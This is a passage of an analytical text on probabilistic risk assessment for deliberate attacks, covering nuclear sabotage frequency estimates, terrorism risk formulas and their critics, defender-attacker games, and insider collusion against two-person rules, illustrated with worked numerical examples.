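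Interruption depends on early detection. Suppose that the guards need five minutes to respond and that the attackers have to pass three sensors:

- The first detects them with probability 0.5, when they have nine minutes of work left.
- The second detects them with probability 0.8, when they have six minutes left.
- The third detects them with probability 0.9, when they have two minutes left.

An alarm from the third sensor comes too late, so only the first two count. If these work independently, both miss the attackers with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards win four times out of five when they arrive in time, the protection is effective with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The attackers succeed in the other 28 per cent of cases.

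This calculation again assumes that the sensors fail independently. Attackers who can disable the alarm system, perhaps with help from an insider, get past both sensors at once. The probability of interruption then falls from 0.9 to nearly zero, even if each sensor performed perfectly in its own tests.

The 28 per cent is also conditional on an attempt, so calculating an annual risk from it requires an attempt rate. One attempt per thousand reactor-years would give 2.8 × 10^-4 successful attacks per reactor-year, and one per million would give 2.8 × 10^-7. If every successful attack melted the core, attempts would have to be rarer than about one per 2,800 reactor-years, or one every 28 years in a fleet of 100 reactors, for sabotage alone to stay within the NRC's goal of 10^-4. A plant can satisfy a security rule without this calculation, because the rule requires it to defeat the assumed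 attackers however unlikely an attack is.

The result applies only to attackers who fit the description and follow the route that the analyst considered. Analysts can allow for other routes by looking for the one with the weakest defences. It is harder to allow for how the defences affect attackers' plans. Stronger defences may deter some attackers and send others to a different target, so the attempt rate can change along with the probability of success.

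### An attempt to calculate the frequency

Andrews and colleagues described their study as the first attempt to calculate core-melt frequency from historical acts of sabotage and tampering. The NRC had asked for a ranking of 25 changes to the design and operation of nuclear plants, and the team needed a baseline to measure improvements against. The team used "sabotage" only for acts that start an accident sequence, and "tampering" for equipment damage that doesn't start one and matters only if an accident begins before someone repairs it.

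The team had two sets of records. The NRC listed 833 security events from 1976 to 1983 at the facilities it regulated, including 424 bomb threats. The Department of Energy recorded more than 4,000 violations at its own facilities over 35 years, mostly theft, mischief and minor misconduct. From these the team selected events that had damaged plant systems or could have done so. It weighted each event by how well it seemed to predict serious damage at an operating plant, then divided the weighted total by 575 reactor-years, its figure for the operating experience of American plants up to 1983.

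The estimate for the most serious category, in which somebody starts an accident and also disables the safety equipment, was based on a single event. Department of Energy data listed the destruction of SL-1, a test reactor in Idaho, as a suspected deliberate act. Because SL-1 differed so much from a commercial plant, the team counted it as a tenth of an event. Dividing 0.1 by 575 reactor-years gives 1.7 × 10^-4 per reactor-year.

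Ordinary risk assessments assume that failures are independent, and the team had to correct for this when analysing tampering. Suppose tampering disables both of a plant's redundant pumps 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who adds 0.01 to each pump's failure probability and then multiplies the two will get a contribution of about 10^-4 for losing both, but the correct figure is 10^-2. The team avoided this mistake by calculating the probability of a melt given that the tampering had already happened, then multiplying it by the fraction of time a plant spends in the damaged state. With 47 events in 575 reactor-years and an assumed month to discover and repair each one, this fraction is about 0.7 per cent.

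The team applied its model to two plants, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Arkansas Nuclear One. All the numbers in the table are per reactor-year.

| Kind of act | Assumed frequency of the act | Core melts, Grand Gulf | Core melts, Arkansas Nuclear One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering alone | 0.08 | 9 × 10^-7 to 3 × 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| Sabotage alone | 1.7 × 10^-3 | 1 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Sabotage with tampering | 1.7 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-4 |

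The frequency for sabotage without tampering with the safety systems comes from two cases in which people forced a reactor to shut down, apparently to embarrass the management. The team counted each as half an event. Such acts are ten times as frequent in the model as sabotage with tampering, but they contribute roughly a thousandth as much to core melts, because the safety systems are intact and would have to fail by chance. When the saboteur has also tampered with the safety systems, the model sets the failure probabilities of the targeted equipment to one. Nearly every act then ends in a melt, so the result of 2 × 10^-4 is essentially the assumed attempt rate, rounded.

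That result is four times the estimate Rasmussen's team gave for all accidents, and twice the NRC's goal. However, it depends almost entirely on how one classifies SL-1. If the team had counted it as a full event, the attempt rate would have been 1.7 × 10^-3. If the team had treated it as an accident, the category would have had no events, and the same method would have given a rate of zero.

The denominator is questionable too. The NRC's list covered only eight years, and the team assumed that the Department of Energy's events made up for the missing years. The 575 reactor-years came from commercial plants, which did not include SL-1. Most of the recorded damage occurred during construction, when access is easier, but the team counted it as if it had happened at operating plants, using weights to reduce some of its influence.

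Andrews and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They did no rigorous uncertainty analysis, warned that their data might overstate the threat to power reactors, and said that nobody should use the results to judge the absolute risk to the public. They had more confidence in their ranking of proposed changes. Staff at the laboratory scored each change and converted the score into a percentage reduction in the baseline core-melt frequency. For sabotage with tampering, the reduction was 50 per cent (10^-4) for two additional cooling pumps in bunkers, 10 per cent for three full sets of safety equipment, and 5 per cent for a rule that people must work in pairs. If the true baseline is a hundred times lower, every reduction in frequency shrinks by the same factor and the order stays the same. The order still depends on the staff's judgement, and the baseline still matters for deciding whether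 the bunkers are worth their cost.

The NRC published this study three years before the Limerick ruling, but the court was reviewing decisions that the agency's boards had already made by 1985. The study had so many disclaimers that it might not have changed the outcome. Still, it shows that the agency's contractor could produce a rough figure from existing records and openly state its flaws.

### Layers of protection in the process industry

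Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler calculation called layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst picks one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating event occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of each layer of protection. A layer counts only if it works independently of the initiating event and of the other layers.

Suppose that a fault in the control system would overpressurise a tank once in ten years. Operators miss the alarm one time in ten, an automatic safety system fails to shut the process down one time in a hundred, and a mechanical relief valve also fails one time in a hundred. The tank then bursts with a frequency of

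0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6 a year.

The company compares the estimated accident frequency with the frequency it will tolerate and adds another layer of protection if the estimate is too high. To justify multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, engineers keep the safety system separate from the computers that run the process, so that a fault in one is unlikely to disable the other.

In 2017 intruders broke into the control system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and then reached its safety system, where they installed malicious software that became known as Triton. The safety controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. There was no explosion or release.

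In the tank example, an intruder with control of both systems could cause the initiating fault, keep the alarm from the operators and prevent the automatic shutdown. The rate of such intrusions would then replace the first three factors in the product, which together come to 10^-4 a year. The relief valve might still work, since no computer operates it. If intruders gained this much control once in a thousand plant-years and always used it, the tank would burst at a rate of 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5 a year, ten times the rate for accidents.

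Triton is strong evidence that one actor can reach layers that analysts count as independent. It is much weaker evidence about how often this leads to harm, because the safety system shut the plant down. Estimating an attempt rate from it would require knowing how many plants had comparable systems over the same years and how many intrusions nobody noticed.

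## Estimating what a choosing attacker will do

A nuclear regulator can assume an attack without estimating how often attacks will occur, because every plant has to meet the same rule. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had to divide a limited budget among ports, power grids, stadiums and much else, so it needed some estimate of which ones terrorists would attack. National laboratories proposed PRA for this, and analysts have argued ever since about whether a method built to model failures of equipment such as pumps and valves can describe the choices attackers make.

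### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The usual formula is

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is essentially the attempt rate, stated as the probability of an attack in some period. Vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a port has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked this year, an attack has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the risk is three expected deaths this year. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviews more than 60 articles and reports, the research literature centres on these three factors.

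Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the approach, calling expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk while accepting that no single method was likely to be enough. In their view, all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, for terrorism as for earthquakes or engineering. An engineer may give a pump a 1 per cent chance of failing when its bearing has already cracked, because the estimate is based on what the engineer knows. Similarly, an analyst can assign a probability to a terrorist's plan even though the terrorist already knows what it is.

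This is a coherent account of probability. It doesn't settle whether such a number helps anyone choose a defence.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its factors. For example, suppose an arena holds events on half the days of the year. An attack on an event day would succeed with probability 0.6 and, if successful, kill 1,000 people. On other days it would succeed with probability 0.2 and, if successful, kill ten. The average vulnerability is 0.4 and the average consequence is 505 deaths, so with a threat of 0.01 attacks a year the formula gives about two expected deaths a year. If attackers picked a day at random, the correct figure would be about three, because vulnerability and consequence are both higher on event days. If they always picked an event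 day, it would be six.

A railway station is as likely to be attacked as the arena, and an attack there would succeed half the time and, if it succeeded, kill 800 people on any day. The station's risk is four expected deaths a year. The formula ranks the station as riskier than the arena, but the arena is riskier if the attacker can use an events calendar to choose the day.

Cox also pointed out that a government cannot work out how to spend its money well from a list of risk scores. If no affordable measure would reduce the risk at the arena much, but a fence would halve the risk at the station, the fence is the better purchase even if the arena has the higher score.

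### The bioterrorism assessment

DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using an event tree that began with a terrorist group's decision to attack and ended with the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied the probabilities. They estimated how likely terrorists were to select a given target or pathogen just as they might have estimated the chance of an equipment failure.

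In 2008 a National Research Council committee published *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a review that advised DHS to correct its assessment before basing decisions on it. The committee thought the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one pathogen, terrorists may switch to another, but a probability that experts fixed beforehand won't reflect the change.

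The committee also criticized DHS for trying to calculate the effects of repeated attacks, since all the assumptions would change after one attack and the earlier analysis would no longer apply. It further objected that DHS had published only relative risks, so readers could not tell whether the highest-ranking agent was a serious danger or merely worse than the rest.

Five members of the committee restated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts applying the method before the attacks of 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

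Any particular plot is unlikely in advance, so a small product can be correct. An analyst who adds up the probabilities of all the possible plots still gets the full chance of an attack. The mistake is treating the attackers' choices as independent. If one plot in ten targets a skyscraper and one in ten uses an airliner as its weapon, independence would mean that one in a hundred does both. But people who want to destroy a skyscraper look for a weapon that can do it, so the true share could be as high as one in ten.

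DHS (2008) rejected most of this in a technical review of the draft. The department said that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and reported that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed that this was possible. It probably is possible for the defences that existed when the experts answered. But a single number cannot show how terrorists would respond to a defence that the government is only considering, and the assessment was supposed to guide decisions about such defences.

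The department had a better argument against the committee's alternatives, two of which would have calculated which attack would do the most damage. DHS thought it unrealistic to assume that terrorists would know this. A biological attack has many steps, and even the American government, with its elaborate models, could not always predict the consequences. An analyst would need to know what the terrorists *expected* each attack to achieve, and DHS had no such data.

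The participants were not neutral. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, his co-author on the 2010 paper, had polled experts for the department's rebuttal. Gerald Brown, who co-wrote the reply to that paper with Cox, had sat on the committee.

### Estimates that change the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use an example to argue that reasoning attackers differ from earthquakes. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, for which the defender has probably prepared, and the bottom two, which look too hard, and so chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong because the attacker learned it, and the two attacks that the experts thought most likely have a probability of zero.

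Another attacker may have no idea what will work and copy the attack that the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed. The estimate is then self-fulfilling, even if the experts generated it at random. Both attackers could be reading the same analysis, so the risk depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula does not include.

Secrecy doesn't help against a patient attacker, who can watch the target and attack on the first day when the chance of success reaches some threshold. It is only a partial remedy against other attackers, because they can infer a good deal about what the defender fears from the guards and fences.

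Suppose an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Inspectors who test the defences on random days will find an average vulnerability of 0.5. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 succeeds 75 per cent of the time and strikes on the second day on average. One who waits for at least 0.9 succeeds 95 per cent of the time and strikes on the tenth day on average. The inspectors' average therefore underestimates both attackers' success rates.

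### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker who cares only about succeeding can strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 at port A and 0.6 at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

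A conventional analyst reasons that the attacker will choose port B and defends it heavily. If the attacker cannot learn more, defending B heavily is right, because it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives, compared with 480,000 if the defender splits the budget.

Now suppose that the attacker can investigate port B beforehand and find out for certain whether an attack there would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker strikes port B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries port A instead, with a 0.3 chance of success. Heavy protection of port B still saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget now saves

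0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender knows no more about the ports than before, but the better defence has changed because the attacker may learn something later. Weak research would make no difference. If it could only move port B's success probability to 0.4 or 0.8 and port A's to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would choose port B whatever the result.

Brown and Cox list three pairs of attack probabilities, all consistent with what the defender knows. The table shows each pair with the expected deaths, in thousands, under the same assumptions. An attacker who can research both ports chooses port A after finding that both attacks would succeed, and does not attack after finding that neither would.

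| What the attacker can research | Attack probability, port A | Attack probability, port B | Deaths if A is defended | Deaths if B is defended | Deaths if the budget is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| Port B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 612 | 180 | 144 |
| Both ports | 0.3 | 0.42 | 450 | 342 | 144 |

A set of possibilities like this is called an uncertainty set. Brown and Cox recommend the robust choice, which is the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. Here that is splitting the budget, which allows at most 144,000 expected deaths, while defending port B could allow 342,000.

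This caution adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker cannot research either port. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker can research either both ports or neither. Defending port B then has the lower expected loss as long as the chance that the attacker can research both is below about 23 per cent. A robust choice ignores that chance, which makes sense only if nobody can estimate it. The robust choice also depends on which cases the analyst includes.

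In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both ports succeeds with probability 0.72, compared with 0.6 for an attacker who can't. This contradicts their conclusion that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can do this research. They base that conclusion on the chance of any attack, which research reduces from 1 to 0.72, but the informed attacker attacks only when success is certain, so every attack succeeds. Their related advice to convince attackers that a plan would fail is sound, but it doesn't follow that better-informed attackers pose less risk.

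Past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. In another of their examples, terrorists have used two kinds of attack, X and Y. The defender knows only the top row of this table, and the attackers know the rest.

| | Attack X succeeded | Attack Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

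Y is about twice as likely as X to succeed for both kinds of attacker, and looks harder only because ordinary attackers have made nearly all the attempts at it. The defender therefore concludes that X is four times as likely to succeed and spends the whole budget against it. If the defence against X pushed everyone towards Y and the success rates held, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29 to 49 per cent. Brown and Cox do not explain why elite attackers who knew this had nearly always chosen X, and the figure of 91 per cent rests on eleven attempts. The example still shows that a measured vulnerability can reflect who has attacked so far as much as how strong the defences are.

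### The argument over expert judgement

Ezell replied in a letter to the journal. As Brown and Cox quote it in their answer, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Ezell thought they had repackaged limitations his own paper had already identified. He called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know, and complained that toy examples did not prove that other methods would work on a real problem.

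Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack. An analyst who has only the top row of the table above may try hard to think like a terrorist and still defend against the wrong attack. One toy example is enough to refute a general claim.

That is correct about the claim that terrorism and natural hazards do not differ fundamentally. But a constructed example cannot show how often the formula misleads people in practice. An attacker who always picks the middle of the defender's ranking can make the estimate wrong by responding to it, though real attackers may pay less attention to the ranking.

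The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict such events. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgement* (2005) for the claim that expert probabilities for political and military events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a Pentagon project that required 80 per cent accuracy in predicting international crises. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that project. Its staff had found that they could nearly reach that accuracy with a naive model that relied on whether a conflict was already going on, plus a few facts such as population and mountainous terrain. A model that only repeats the last observation misses every new conflict. Similarly, predicting each day that a target will not be attacked is accurate until an attack happens.

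Brown and Cox make the stronger case in this exchange, but they go too far when they write that better risk analysis is easy. They complain that nobody has shown the formula to perform better than chance, but they offer no record of predicted attacks for their own methods either.

### The case for ordinary risk assessment

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart argue that officials have used too little conventional analysis. They note that increases in American domestic security spending totaled more than a trillion dollars in the decade after 2001. They accuse officials of dwelling on worst cases, exaggerating what terrorists can do, and adding probabilities that they should multiply.

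They avoid predicting attacks by asking how many there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. A measure breaks even when

attacks per year × reduction in the chance of success × loss per attack = cost per year.

If a measure costs $100 million a year, lowers an attack's chance of success by 0.5 and protects against a loss of $1 billion, it breaks even at one attack every five years. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the increase in American security spending as a whole would have to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, to break even.

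The defences themselves may explain why so few attacks occur. Mueller and Stewart allow for this by counting attacks that the spending deters, but deterrence alone is unlikely to account for four attacks a day. Their result is good evidence that total spending was too high, at least for attacks of the size they assumed. It is less useful for deciding where to put the next guard when attackers can go elsewhere, which is the problem Brown and Cox addressed.

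Their advice to multiply the probabilities of each step also needs care. Suppose a plot has ten steps and terrorists complete each step half the time. If the steps were independent, about one plot in 1,000 would succeed. But suppose half of all groups are competent and complete each step with probability 0.9, while the rest do so with probability 0.1. The average for each step is still 0.5, yet about 17 per cent of plots succeed, because a group that gets through the early steps is almost certainly competent.

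### Defender-attacker games

In a defender-attacker game, the analyst works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. Cox recommended models of this kind in 2008. The National Research Council's committee suggested adding a third step, in which the defender responds to the attack with whatever the earlier investments have made available.

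Suppose a city has two pumping stations. Losing the north station would cost the city $60 million, and losing the south station would cost it $40 million. An attack on an unguarded station always succeeds, and each guard at a station lowers the chance of success there by ten percentage points. The city has ten guards, and the attacker can see where they are.

Suppose first that experts estimate a 70 per cent chance that an attack will hit the north station and a 30 per cent chance that it will hit the south. A guard at the north station then reduces the expected damage by 0.7 × 0.1 × 60 = $4.2 million, and a guard at the south by only $1.2 million. On these estimates, all ten guards should go north, which leaves an expected damage from an attack of 0.3 × 40 = $12 million. But an attacker who sees where the guards are will go south and do $40 million of damage.

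With six guards at the north station and four at the south, the expected damage from an attack is $60 million × 0.4 = $24 million at the north and $40 million × 0.6 = $24 million at the south. The attacker could expect to do $28 million of damage at the south station if the city moved one guard north, or $30 million at the north station if it moved one south. Six and four is therefore the best arrangement. The city can find it without any attack probabilities because the expected damage is the same at both stations.

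But the city has assumed that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and measures damage the way the city does. DHS criticized the models the committee proposed on similar grounds.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. The defender doesn't know the attacker's aims and beliefs, so the defender describes them with probability distributions. For each possible defence, the analyst then

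1. draws one set of aims and beliefs from the distributions,
2. works out which attack would be best for an attacker who had them,
3. repeats this many thousands of times, and
4. takes the share of draws that lead to each attack as its probability.

P(*a* | *d*) is the probability of attack *a* given defence *d*. To find the expected damage under *d*, the defender multiplies the probability of each attack by the expected damage from it, then adds the results for all attacks. The defender picks the *d* with the smallest sum.

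Suppose the city believes that the attacker wants publicity. The north station is in the city centre, and the attacker values destroying it at 60, which is also what the city would lose. The south station is out of sight, and the city thinks the value *v* that the attacker places on destroying it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30.

With seven guards at the north station and three at the south, an attack on the north succeeds with probability 0.3 and is worth 18 to the attacker. An attack on the south succeeds with probability 0.7 and is worth 0.7*v*. The attacker prefers the north if *v* is below about 25.7, as it is in 86 per cent of draws. The expected damage to the city is 0.86 × 18 + 0.14 × 28, or about $19.4 million. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements.

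| Guards at north and south | Probability that the attacker chooses north | Expected damage ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 100% | 24.0 |
| 7 and 3 | 86% | 19.4 |
| 8 and 2 | 50% | 22.0 |
| 9 and 1 | 22% | 29.3 |

Seven and three is now the best arrangement. The attack probabilities change with the defence, so the analyst cannot ask experts for them once and reuse them. Instead, the experts judge what the attacker wants, and the analyst derives the probabilities from those judgements.

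Some analysts take a shortcut and make the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. With seven guards north, three south and *v* at 15, an attack on the north is worth 18 and an attack on the south 10.5, so the shortcut gives the north a probability of 63 per cent. But an attacker who calculated these values correctly would choose the north every time, so the shortcut is better suited to an attacker who makes mistakes.

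### One plan, two failures

So far the attacker has struck only one station. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a group attacks both stations on the same night. The north station has six guards and the south has four. The attack succeeds with probability 0.4 at the north station and 0.6 at the south. Assume that once the attacks are under way, events at one station do not affect the other.

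Over a year, the north station is lost with probability 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the south station with probability 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. An analyst who had only these two figures and assumed independence would multiply them and get 2.4 × 10^-5 for losing both. The correct figure is

0.01 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4 × 10^-3,

which is a hundred times higher. The product counts the 1 per cent chance of an attack twice, as if a separate group had to decide to attack each station. The rarer such plans are, the larger the error: if they came once in 10,000 years, the product would be too low by a factor of 10,000. No shared equipment is involved, and engineers who inspected the two stations would find nothing that connects them.

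If the same forged pass works at both gates, the outcomes on the night are also linked, and the probability of losing both stations could be as high as 4 × 10^-3. If a group has the means to attack only one station, losing one to that group means the other was spared, and the probability of losing both to that group is zero. The dependence between the failures can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the attackers' resources.

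The attackers' aim also changes the best defence. Suppose that either station can supply the whole city, so serious harm comes only from losing both. With six guards at one station and four at the other, an attack on both succeeds 24 per cent of the time. With five at each, it succeeds 25 per cent of the time, the worst possible result for the city. With all ten at one station, it never succeeds, so the arrangement that was a bad choice against an attacker who wanted to damage a single station is the best one here. To choose the best arrangement, the city therefore needs to know the attackers' aim as well as the strength of its guards.

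### How far the assumptions hold

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options and aims, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Real attackers may have outdated information. In the pumping-station game this hardly affects the damage estimate, because with six guards at the north station and four at the south, the expected damage is $24 million whichever station the attacker picks. An error by the city about how effective its guards are matters more. If those at the south station are only half as effective as the city thinks, an attack there succeeds with probability 0.8 and does $32 million of expected damage.

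The game was also simple because the attacker could see the guards. If the city hides them, the attacker has to guess where they are, which depends on where the city expects an attack. If the city expects an attack in the north, it puts all its guards there, so an attacker who foresees this goes south. If the city foresees that too, it puts all its guards in the south, and an attacker who reasons one step further goes north, so the answer reverses with each step of reasoning.

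Game theorists stop this regress with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans from which neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. Here the city places its guards at random, with an average of six at the north station, and the attacker goes north with probability 0.4. The expected damage is again $24 million. But each side can work this out only if it knows what the other wants. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't require that knowledge, but the analyst needs a probability distribution for what the attacker believes about the city, including what the attacker thinks the city believes about the attacker. In practice analysts have to stop after a level or two and fill in the rest by judgement, and when the guards are hidden, the level at which they stop can determine which station they defend.

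The results also depend on judgements about the attacker's aims. If the city widens its range for *v* from 0–30 to 0–60, the probability that the attacker goes north, with seven guards there, falls from 86 to 43 per cent. Seven and three remains the best arrangement, but only just, at $23.7 million compared with $24 million for six and four. The wider range halves the probability without changing the decision, so uncertainty about aims is a bigger problem for an analyst who needs the probability for a safety case than for one who only has to place guards.

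If the city is wrong and the attacker values the south station at 40, the seven-and-three split leads to an attack on the south and $28 million of expected damage. Compared with six and four, this split reduces expected damage by about $4.6 million if the city's original belief about the attacker is right, and increases it by $4 million if the attacker shares the city's values. If those are the only two possibilities, acting on the belief is worthwhile only when it is at least 47 per cent likely to be right.

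None of these calculations gives the attempt rate, because they assume an attack and work out its target. Modeling an attacker who may choose not to attack also requires an estimate of how much the attacker values doing nothing, and the defender has no better evidence for that than for the attacker's other values.

Outcomes could in principle show which distribution is right, but there are very few of them. An attack on the north station is twice as likely under the narrower range for *v* as under the wider one, so each such attack would double the odds on the narrower range. Five in a row would be fairly strong evidence. But the city would have changed its defences long before the fifth, and as the National Research Council's committee observed of bioterrorism, the old assumptions would no longer apply after the first attack.

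Exercises can fill some of the gaps in the historical record. The National Academies, to which the Council belongs, describe games in which one team plays terrorists with limited resources and information. These games can show how group dynamics and unconventional thinking affect the choice of attack, which a model of a perfectly rational attacker leaves out. The organisers must still give the players goals, and the attacker's goals are the input the defender knows least about.

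Parnell and colleagues suggested comparing the results of several credible models. DHS had done something like this in 2006, when it ran a simpler decision analysis alongside its event tree and found that the two agreed on 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities. That agreement is weaker evidence that the priorities were right if the same experts supplied the numbers for both models, because a mistake in their view of terrorists would appear in both rankings.

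## Insiders and collusion among safeguards

The pumping-station calculations left out the possibility that guards might be disloyal, but people who protect something usually know how to damage it. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. An estimate of how often human safeguards fail together has to include the chance that they collude.

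### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for any task in which one person alone could cause a catastrophe, such as opening a vault or handling a nuclear weapon. Suppose each member of staff is disloyal with probability 10^-3. If loyalties are independent, both members of a pair are disloyal with probability 10^-6, so the rule makes the vault a thousand times safer than with one person in charge.

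Now suppose that a disloyal person manages to recruit the other one time in ten. A pair contains exactly one disloyal person with probability of about 2 × 10^-3, so

P(both disloyal) ≈ 2 × 10^-3 × 0.1 + 10^-6 ≈ 2 × 10^-4.

This is 200 times the figure under independence, and nearly all of it comes from recruitment. The rule still reduces the risk, but by a factor of five instead of a thousand.

Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, according to Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. If disloyalty were independent, the probability that all three collude would be 10^-9. If one disloyal person has to recruit the other two, each with probability 0.1, it is about 3 × 10^-5, and the third person reduces the risk by a factor of only about seven compared with two people. Better screening also reduces the risk less than independence would imply. Under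 a two-person rule, halving the share of disloyal staff halves the risk of collusion through recruitment, rather than quartering it.

The one-in-ten figure assumes that disloyal people must work with whichever partner the roster gives them. They might instead be able to choose from ten colleagues and tell which ones would agree. If each would agree with probability 0.1, the chance of finding at least one accomplice is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. Managers could draw the pairs at random for every shift, but someone with one willing colleague among ten would still be paired with them about once in ten shifts. However, a colleague who refuses may report the approach, and the calculation does not include this benefit of the rule.

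### How many people have access

Sometimes one disloyal person is enough. This is so when each person can do the harm alone, or can disable something that all the others rely on, as a guard can by switching off the alarm or telling thieves when the patrol passes. The chance that at least one of n people is disloyal is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which rises with every person hired. A two-person rule means that the attackers need two disloyal people, but the figure of 10^-6 is for one particular pair, and a site with 100 authorised staff has 4,950 possible pairs. The table assumes that p is 10^-3 and that nobody recruits anybody.

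| People with access | At least one is disloyal | At least two are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |

Two disloyal people on a staff of 100 may never discover each other or share a shift, so the last column overstates the danger in that respect. A manager who quotes a probability of one in a million for the whole site understates the danger by a factor of up to 4,600.

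### Insiders who acted together

Insiders sometimes conspire, though many security experts doubt it. Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, report that a Sandia National Laboratories study of major heists found conspiracies to be more common than single insiders. They also cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material. Most of the experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to a group of insiders.

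Neither proportion is a recruitment rate, and one of them matches the one in ten assumed above only by coincidence. Thieves who can act alone have little reason to involve anyone else, so the share of crimes that are conspiracies depends partly on the defences. A list of crimes also leaves out the approaches that colleagues turned down, so it can't show how often an approach succeeds.

Two Sikh bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, in October 1984. That June, government forces had moved against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. One guard was a long-serving favourite of Gandhi's, and the other had only recently joined. An analyst who had estimated each man's chance of betrayal from his record and multiplied the two would have missed that a single political event could turn both men at once. Officials had posted extra security at the residence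 after death threats, but the officer in charge later said that they had been preparing for an attack from outside.

A two-person rule can fail even when both people are loyal. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. If both managers were honest, p was zero, but the rule still failed because one gang had planned to coerce both, and background checks would not have helped.

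### Sagan's argument against adding guards

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials sent more guards to nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

The first is that an extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine stops on one flight in a thousand, and that each catches fire and destroys the aircraft on one flight in a million. The chance of a crash is about 10^-3 with one engine and 3 × 10^-6 with two. A third engine leaves it at about 3 × 10^-6, and a fourth raises it to 4 × 10^-6, because by then a fire is a likelier cause of a crash than all the engines stopping. The human equivalent of the fire is a guard who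 works for the attackers. In one database, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

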